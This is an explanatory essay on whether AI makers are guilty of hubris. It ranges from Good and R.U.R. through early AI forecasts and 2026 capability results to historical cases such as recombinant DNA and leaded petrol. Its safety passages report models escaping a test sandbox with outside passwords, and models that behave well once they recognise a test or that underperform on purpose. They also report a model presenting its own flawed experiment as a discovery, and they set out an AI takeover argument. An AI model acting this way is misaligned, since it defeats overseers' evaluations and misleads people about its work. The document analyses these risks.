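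The argument does not require anyone to aim at superintelligence. A company that wanted only cheaper chips would use the best designer it could get, and once that designer was a machine, the process would have begun. Good himself wanted an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and it gives only half a sentence to the condition that the machine be docile. He later changed his mind. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

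### R.U.R.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), written in Czech in 1920, introduced the word "robot". In the play, two attempts to play God fail, and the robots that destroy humanity come from ordinary cost-cutting. Old Rossum, a physiologist, is guilty of hubris. He wants to prove that God is no longer necessary, and spends ten years making a man who lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, shuts the old man up in a laboratory. In a fit of grandeur he also builds giants twelve feet tall, but their limbs keep snapping off. He succeeds when he asks what kind of worker would be cheapest and leaves out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as happiness and the ability to play the piano. The factory eventually sells these robots by the thousand.

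Most of the people who run the factory mean well. Domin, the general manager, wants to free humanity from drudgery. His wife, Helena, pities the robots and wants them to be more like people, so Dr Gall secretly alters a few hundred of them. Meanwhile, the shareholders demand more robots and governments form them into armies, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You’re Not a Robot* recounts. The altered robots then lead a revolt that kills everyone except one builder, Alquist.

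Shortly before the end, the managers discuss whose fault it was. Domin still defends his dream of abolishing toil. In the exchange that Blackbird (2022) reprints, Alquist answers that the shareholders dreamed only of dividends, which are "the ruin of mankind". Busman, who looks after the company's money, says demand controlled the output and the managers only went along with it.

George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, and Čapek thought the critics paid too much attention to the robots. Seton Hill University's *RUR* reports that he replied in *The Saturday Review* in 1923 that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He added that his opposed characters are each right. Domin is right that machines free people from hard labour, Alquist that they demoralise people, and Busman that only industry can meet modern needs. Even the robots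 are right to revolt. Čapek believed that modern conflicts more often set one truth against another than truth against selfish error. He may have been too kind to Gall, who, like Victor Frankenstein, hid his most dangerous work from the people around him.

### Systems and stories

Two philosophers of technology went further than Čapek and argued that nobody directs the process. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Jacques Ellul of France wrote that once engineers can compare two methods, nobody really chooses between them, because the more efficient one always wins. Martin Heidegger of Germany gave the example of a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now takes his orders from the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger thought that modern technology leads people to see everything, including themselves, as stock waiting for use, and that no human being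 had caused this. The technology investor Evan Zimmerman (2026) replies that technology, like evolution, depends on chance as well as logic, and that people decide which machines to build and how far to take them. His view has some historical support, since Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but, after a referendum in 1978, never switched it on.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the old stories about technological ambition mislead people. Gardels's *You Are Equal To The Spirit You Understand* recounts a conversation in which Harari says that *Faust* and *Frankenstein* comfort their audiences. In these stories, people try to create a utopia with technology, something goes wrong, and the audience learns that nobody can make anything better than a human being. Harari finds Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* far more frightening because the plan succeeds.

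He is a little unfair to both works, since Goethe's Homunculus is cleverer than the scholar who made him, and Victor's creature is stronger and hardier than any man. But both artificial beings end badly, and people who know only such endings may watch for a machine that breaks down and overlook one that works so well that they stop making decisions themselves.

In a transcript at The Singju Post, Harari also disagrees with the many mythologies that blame a flaw in human nature that makes people reach for powers they cannot use wisely. He says in Audible's *With “Nexus,” Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment* that most humans are good, but that good people make bad decisions when they have bad information. Their power also comes from working together in huge numbers. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari points out that the most brilliant physicist could not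 build an atom bomb alone. She would need miners, builders and farmers, and a shared story to make them all cooperate. Victor Frankenstein works alone in a top-floor room, so his example can't show how millions of people might lose control of something while each does a sensible job.

This is a good criticism of the stories, but bad information cannot be the whole explanation. In the same Audible interview, Harari says people know that nuclear weapons and AI could escape their control and destroy them, and go ahead anyway. If he is right, they already have the information that matters most.

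### Why care may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who heads it, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the makers' good intentions would not save anybody. To build a modern AI system, engineers set up a network of billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them until the system's answers score well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow these systems rather than craft them. Rewarding good behaviour need not produce the goals that the engineers intended, as Soares's comparison with natural selection suggested. They argue that a system far more capable than people would use the world's matter and energy for whatever goals it had, and that it need not hate anyone to do so, just as a builder need not hate the ants under a new car park.

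Loving humanity does not help an engineer work out which of an AI's billions of numbers to change. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to be dangerous, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI companies of being as overconfident as alchemists, but they think a modest company using the same methods would also get everyone killed. They want governments to ban the work everywhere by treaty.

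The conclusion depends on two claims that many AI researchers reject: that good behaviour in training is very poor evidence of good behaviour later, and that practising on weaker systems does little to prepare developers for stronger ones. If either claim is wrong, the makers' character matters, because a careful company would practise more often than a proud one and pay more attention to the results.

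### Two cautious laboratories

Even if care would make the machine safe, competition could prevent people from being careful. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to wait for more safety research or race ahead. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how well each would fare, counting both the safety of the world and the laboratory's own survival, with A's score first.

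| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both laboratories are cautious in that each prefers both waiting to any other outcome, including racing alone and winning. But a laboratory that waits alone gets the worst result, because it loses staff and customers and the other laboratory still builds the machine hastily.

Let *t* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. A can expect a score of 10*t* if it waits and 8*t* + 4(1 − *t*) if it races, so waiting is better only if *t* is more than two-thirds. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will wait, waiting is worth 6 and racing is worth 6.4, so A races. B reasons the same way about A and also races. Both score 4 when they could have scored 10, though neither is greedy or reckless and each thought the other would probably wait.

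The remedy in this case is trust, because both laboratories would choose to wait if inspectors could show each that the other had stopped. The problem is harder if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, because then each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to stop would not hold unless some authority penalised whoever broke it.

Pride can still affect the scores. A laboratory may rate its own hastily built machine at 8 and its rival's at 0 partly because it believes its people are wiser. If both laboratories believe this, at least one is mistaken, and the mistake makes the race more likely.

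### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. One would expect such a request from a laboratory in the table, which wants everyone to wait but fears waiting alone.

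In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This would interrupt the cycle that Good described. With a 90-day wait, a laboratory could build only about four such models a year, however fast its machines could design their successors. Amodei still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would use the rules to its own advantage. Sacks may be right about some of the rules, but a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

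Controlling the pace of AI development would not settle how much power to give AI systems. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both supported keeping humans in charge. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

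The distinction is sensible, but many small tasks can add up to something like government. Harari's examples are a bank that lets an AI system decide who gets a loan and a court that lets one influence a sentence. A bank manager who hands the decision to the system because it makes fewer mistakes is being modest, if anything. If every bank and court does the same, people may hand over a great deal of authority without ever voting on it.

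### Whether this excuses anyone

A danger without a villain is convenient for anyone who might otherwise look like one. If competition is to blame, each executive can say that stopping would achieve nothing, and everyone can go on building with a clear conscience. Talk of inevitability has the same effect. When Audible's interviewer asked Harari whether people should take the Faustian bargain of AI, he answered that it was not really a question, "because it's happening". (He went on to ask for safety checks like those on cars and medicines, so he did not think that people were helpless.)

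The excuse is sometimes true, but outsiders can check it. A small company far behind the leaders probably could stop without changing much. The claim is less plausible for a leading company, because its rivals race partly to catch up with it. In the earlier formula, the difference between *p* and *q* may be close to zero for one laboratory acting alone and large for several acting together. An executive who justifies carrying on by saying that stopping alone would change little therefore has a reason to work for an agreement among laboratories, and outsiders can see whether the company is doing so.

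The makers also influence how much their rivals trust them. In the table, a laboratory that breaks a public promise to wait may push its rival's estimate of *t* below two-thirds, which would make it partly responsible for the race it complains about.

People can be at fault without being proud. Fishermen may empty a bay because each expects the others to take whatever he leaves, and it would be wrong to accuse them of hubris. But if they agree on a quota and one of them bribes the inspector, he is to blame for what happens to the fish, even if he is humble.

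## Whether thinking machines were beyond human reach

Laboratories can race towards a dangerous machine only if someone can build it, and many critics of AI have said that nobody can. This claim is easier to test than the other accusations because it leads to predictions. The critics were right for several decades, but they are now mostly wrong.

### Early predictions

In 1957 the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon told an audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He was also speaking for his collaborator Allen Newell, as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) recounts. They expected a computer to become world chess champion, write music that critics admired, and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in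 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

Simon's most famous forecast, in his essay collection *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He had first published the sentence in 1960, so the forecast had failed by 1980, or by 1985 if the twenty years are counted from the 1965 book.

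Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. He points out that people usually leave out what Simon wrote next. Simon expected people to keep some jobs by comparative advantage, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to practise law and leave him the typing. He thought people would keep the work in which machines had the smallest lead, such as handling objects in rough surroundings and dealing with customers face to face.

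Marvin Minsky was as hopeful as Simon. In the textbook *Computation*, Minsky (1967) was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and he may well have been telling the truth, since the article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months by itself.

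Other researchers were less sure. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, the computer that ran Samuel's checkers program, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

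### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, was the most substantial early critic. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965, and he expanded it into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had a few early successes and concluded that they would soon turn lead into gold. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress towards the moon.

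The programs Dreyfus studied applied explicit rules to explicit facts, and he argued that this method could not determine which facts matter. For someone betting on a horse race, the horse's age and record usually matter, but on a particular day the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer can add a rule about quarrels, but the program then needs another rule to decide when quarrels are relevant. That rule needs a further rule for applying it, and so on, unless something other than a rule stops the regress.

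Dreyfus thought that people's bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out, so they never consider the rest. Much of what people know is also a skill rather than a set of facts. A cyclist leans into a bend without calculating the angle, and a chess master notices that one corner of the board looks weak before working out any moves. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the last edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) quotes Pascal's remark that the mind does such things "tacitly, naturally, and without technical rules". If most intelligence is like this, adding more facts and rules will not produce it.

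AI researchers knew about the difficulty. Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) cites Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who had written that a person must constantly pick out the patterns relevant to a task from a mass of data. But AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser had expected to side with them, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he judged the report largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

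The mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict without relying on philosophical arguments. The British research council that funded AI had asked him for an outsider's opinion, and in 1973 he reported that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", which chess illustrates. If each player has about 30 possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead, counting both sides, must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, positions, which takes less than a second at a million positions a second. Looking ten moves ahead means examining 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, positions, which takes almost nineteen years at the same speed. Methods that worked on small puzzles therefore failed on realistic problems.

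Lighthill also repeated the suggestion that men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children, a motive that could also describe Victor Frankenstein's. After his report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

### Who was right by 1990

By 1990 Dreyfus and Lighthill had won the argument about the methods of their time. According to American Heritage (2001), Minsky had admitted by 1982 that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The commercial successes were "expert systems", which applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them, which could only configure orders, saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year.

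The victory was narrower than it looked, because Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer following explicit rules. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon had already guessed that recognising patterns and translating languages might require another kind of machine, in which groups of components work together and no single component has a job that anyone can easily describe. This is a fair description of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Minsky himself helped to delay such programs. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do certain things, and funding for research on them soon fell to almost nothing.

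A neural network trained on an enormous amount of text can usually explain why a jockey's quarrel with a horse's owner might affect a race, even though nobody has written it a rule about jockeys. Dreyfus doubted networks too, because he thought they would generalise as people do only if they had similar bodies and needs. This prediction was separate from his criticism of hand-written rules, and engineers did not have the computing power to test it properly until long after 1990.

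### What machines can do in late 2026

The results in mathematics are the hardest to reconcile with the general claim that thinking machines are beyond human reach. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came from work with Claude, Anthropic's model, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports results on two open problems in the physics of black holes. For one of them, the model finished a calculation that physicists had abandoned in 2003 as too laborious. Computers now prove theorems, as Simon predicted, and Samuel's claim that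 a machine puts out only what people put in now sounds very strange.

Paid work is a broader test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* called the outcome damning, and Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, wrote that the study suggested AI could not replace workers "if it tried". Within eight months the best score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The journalists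 had described the October 2025 results accurately, but a reader who took their articles as a forecast would have underestimated the following year's best score by a factor of about sixteen.

A score of 41.3% still means that the agent failed on most of the projects. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee on any of them. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A partial score can also make a model look more useful than it is. A manager would send back work that meets 65% of the requirements, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains.

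One of their examples fits Dreyfus's argument. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up at once. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from thezvi, complains that the next version solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

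Dreyfus's emphasis on the body holds up best for physical tasks. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best one played a toy piano, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. When the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. The laundry result also fits Simon's prediction that people would keep rough physical work longest. Models may get better at such tasks, however. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

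Machines also cannot yet fully do AI research, which matters for Good's argument that machines would design better machines. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that they cannot yet automate it. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

So critics who call machines incapable are left with a list of particular weaknesses. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" an artificial general intelligence, on a definition that covers only intellectual work at a computer. That definition excludes most jobs but includes much that Dreyfus thought rule-following machines would never do.

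### Incapacity as protection

People could put off the question of control while machines were weak. In 1963 Shannon considered what to do if machines became cleverer than people and began to take over. He said the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. His answer was sensible at the time, but only because machines still had so little intelligence.

The risk can change a lot without the machines becoming any more hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that somebody can build a machine capable of a disaster, and a 10% chance that such a machine would cause one. The chance of disaster is then 0.1%. If the chance of building the machine rises to 50%, the chance of disaster rises to 5%. People who never worked on reducing the 10%, because the 1% made it seem unimportant, would then be starting late.

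The inability to build thinking machines also protected people from each other. A government that recorded a million five-minute telephone calls a day would once have needed more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to them. The expense protected most callers, regardless of the law. Software that transcribes and summarises speech removes that protection, even if it is not superintelligent. The charges of lost control and domination therefore matter more as the charge of incapacity weakens.

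### Calling AI both hype and a danger

Critics who call AI both empty hype and dangerously powerful contradict themselves only if they mean the same machine doing the same task at the same time, and they may have different tasks in mind. For example, Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws. An employer might reasonably decline to use the model as a researcher and still worry about attackers using it to find security flaws.

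A success rate too low for a customer can also be high enough for a criminal. An agent that completes only 2.5% of its jobs would ruin a design firm. But if a thief makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 2.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 92% (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). The thief can ignore the failures as long as nobody notices them.

A critic may also be worried about the companies rather than the machines. Ball and Bender can say without contradiction that executives exaggerate what AI does and that the exaggeration gives them power. This criticism is weaker when the products do what the executives said they would. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which at first considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release, began selling Fable, a model of the same class, to the public in June 2026. The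 company may have been sincere both times, since Fable has safeguards that block risky requests, and the security flaws that later versions found were real, though a cynic will see an advertisement followed by a product launch.

### Overconfidence about safety

Simon was overconfident about capability, but his prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 could be checked, and that year the champion was still human. An engineer's claim that a powerful system is safe has no such date, and it covers everything the system might ever do, including in situations nobody has thought of. Another month without an accident is what one would expect from a safe system, but also from a dangerous one that has not yet had the chance to cause harm.

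Laboratories publish safety scores. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be closed off, and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of the same awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. thezvi expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is less safe.

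Recognising a test can inflate a model's safety score much more than its capability score. The model can pass a safety exam by behaving well until the exam ends, but it still has to prove the theorem to pass a mathematics exam. It could also fail the mathematics exam on purpose, which would make its capability score too low.

Even a test that no model recognised as a test would reveal little about rare failures. If a model passed 1,800 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 (3 ÷ 1,800), at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that handled a million similar tasks a day would fail more than 1,600 times a day.

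A company that correctly predicted how capable its models would become has earned some trust on that subject. Sceptics may have laughed at it for years, and its staff may understandably have stopped listening to outsiders. Ignoring outsiders would be dangerous when it comes to safety, where the company has no similar record of being right.

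## How well past warnings of hubris predicted harm

Critics who accuse inventors of hubris usually expect harm to follow. We can check this expectation against older technologies because, decades after the accusations, we know at least some of what happened. The table sorts five well-known cases by whether prominent critics accused the makers of overreaching and whether serious harm followed. The zip fastener, in the last box, is an example of the thousands of inventions that drew no such accusations and caused no serious harm.

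| | Serious harm | No serious harm found |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent warnings of hubris** | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA, in vitro fertilisation |
| **Few or none** | Leaded petrol, CFCs | The zip fastener |

Most of the cases fall outside the top left and bottom right boxes, where they would be if accusations of hubris were a good guide to harm. But five famous cases cannot give a reliable rate, and choosing different ones would change the result, so the details of each case are more useful than the count. Rachel Carson ended *Silent Spring* (1962) by calling the "control of nature" a phrase conceived in arrogance, and she was right that pesticides such as DDT were harming birds.

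### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join genes from different species. They usually put this recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from a tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he put off further experiments after a colleague worried that the genes might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory staff.

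In July 1974 Berg and other scientists asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and everyone did. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recall fears that harmless microbes might become resistant to antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where most agreed to resume work under strict rules.

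The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued the rules in 1976. They required both physical and biological barriers. The physical barriers ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). The biological barriers ranged from a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* (EK1) to weakened strains that had been tested for safety by feeding them to animals (EK3). In the middle category, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

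Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped others work out the structure of DNA, thought the rules did not address the main problem. In a letter to *Science* in 1976, he wrote that people could stop splitting the atom or using aerosols, but could not recall a new form of life. He also thought that scientists had mistreated two nuclei, first the atom's and then the cell's, and had crossed a boundary they should not have crossed, according to the Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2015). He made this charge against both technologies, but only splitting the atom has led to serious harm.

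Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* quotes Chargaff asking whether anyone had the right to counteract the "evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" for the sake of a few scientists' ambition and curiosity. Stanley Cohen, a co-inventor of the technique, replied in Time that this wisdom had also produced plague, smallpox and polio. His reply answers the claim that nature knows best well, but it doesn't address the point about recall, because smallpox was also very hard to get rid of.

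The argument reached local politics when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned in a press release of a creation that "turns around to destroy the creator". He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, where he said that his references to Frankenstein were no joke. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the last person he would trust with his health was an expert who insisted there was absolutely no danger. A few days later, Berg (1976) wrote to the council that the risks were largely conjectural and that the NIH rules were stricter than any evidence required. He suggested that the city help monitor the laboratories instead of stopping them.

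Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium, according to Gizmodo. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month one, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) records, and set up a citizens' committee, which questioned scientists for about half a year. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the committee's recommendations. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the city adopted the NIH rules with some additions, banned experiments that needed containment above P3 and EK2, and created a five-member board to oversee the work. The city also applied the rules to privately funded research, which the NIH did not control.

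The epidemics that some feared from recombinant DNA never came. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk were right. Both had helped to raise the alarm, so they were admitting their own mistake, though their careers in the field also gave them a reason to call it safe.

The loosening of the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA gives some evidence against one possible defence of the warnings, that the rules prevented the harm. In December 1978 the NIH issued a revised version, which *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good secondary schools were teaching them. No epidemic followed, as one should have if the rules had been preventing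 it.

The caution did have drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, the virologist Francis Black argued that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk. But settled rules also helped companies. GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) quotes Phillip Sharp, who co-founded the drug company Biogen, as saying that the rules removed a lot of uncertainty and made Cambridge the perfect place for it. The hearings did not keep biotechnology out of Cambridge, but they may get too much credit for attracting it, since a city with two great universities would probably have drawn the industry anyway.

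### In vitro fertilisation

Critics of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) objected that it overstepped human limits and warned that it could cause medical harm. Leon Kass and Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, attacked the method before it had produced a child. In *Fabricated Man* (1970), Ramsey wrote that people ought not to play God before they have learned to be human, and that once they have learned they will not want to. In 1972 he argued that doctors could not ethically try IVF even once, because handling an embryo might damage it in ways nobody could detect until birth, and the child could not consent to the risk.

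This was a serious objection, but accepting it would have made it impossible to learn whether the method was safe, because only the birth of a child could show that. The objection would also apply to ordinary conception, since some children conceived that way have birth defects and they didn't consent to the risk either.

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in July 1978. The millions of IVF children born since have had somewhat higher rates of premature birth and birth defects than other children. Twins account for much of the prematurity, so doctors now often transfer one embryo at a time. Ramsey's medical fear therefore had some basis, but the harms were not nearly enough to justify a ban. Someone who believes that discarding an embryo kills a human being would still move IVF to the left-hand column of the table, regardless of how many healthy babies were born.

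### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb drew warnings of hubris at once. On the day of Hiroshima, the American broadcaster H. V. Kaltenborn told his listeners that, for all anyone knew, "we have created a Frankenstein". The Franck Report, written by physicists two months earlier, had given a more useful warning. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, that the United States could not keep its lead for long, and that an arms race would follow.

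The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and the predicted arms race followed. The larger disaster, a nuclear war between great powers, has not happened, but it has come close. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

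These incidents can support either side. An optimist can point out that the safeguards worked, since the switch held and Petrov judged correctly. A pessimist can reply that a country with many safeguards should not end up relying on the last one.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stops car engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making it at a refinery in New Jersey. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust would fill city streets with lead dust and slowly poison the public. Frank Howard, an oil executive, called the additive an apparent "gift of God".

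Henderson warned of a specific mechanism, and he was right. Lead damages children's brains even in small doses. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans then living by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points per person. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Midgley then helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Here he was trying to make people safer, because the older coolants could poison a household or catch fire, and nobody accused him of hubris. In 1930 he demonstrated that the new gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

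CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them harmless in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light, and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland described this process in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which was worse than the theory had predicted, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), which cite United Nations figures, action since then has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

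The old stories are about stealing fire, flying and making life, so people who knew them were prepared to worry about nuclear technology and genetic engineering. Ovid's myths have no obvious counterpart to a coolant such as CFCs. Chargaff even listed aerosols, many of which contained CFCs, among the things that people could simply stop using. He was right that people could stop using them, but the CFCs already in the air will stay there for decades.

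### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A larger collection of cases might show how often warnings are false. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases in which governments had allegedly regulated a danger that did not exist. Two of them updated the work in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report whose other cases are mostly real dangers that governments ignored. They accepted only four of the 88 as genuine false alarms.

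For the chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, but most of their cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the risk was absent. About a third of the cases were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest did not qualify for other reasons, for example because no government had acted.

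The four that passed were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight (a crop disease), and swine flu. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, and one died. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people got the vaccine and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The officials in charge worried, reasonably, that distribution would then take too long, but they never properly discussed his idea.

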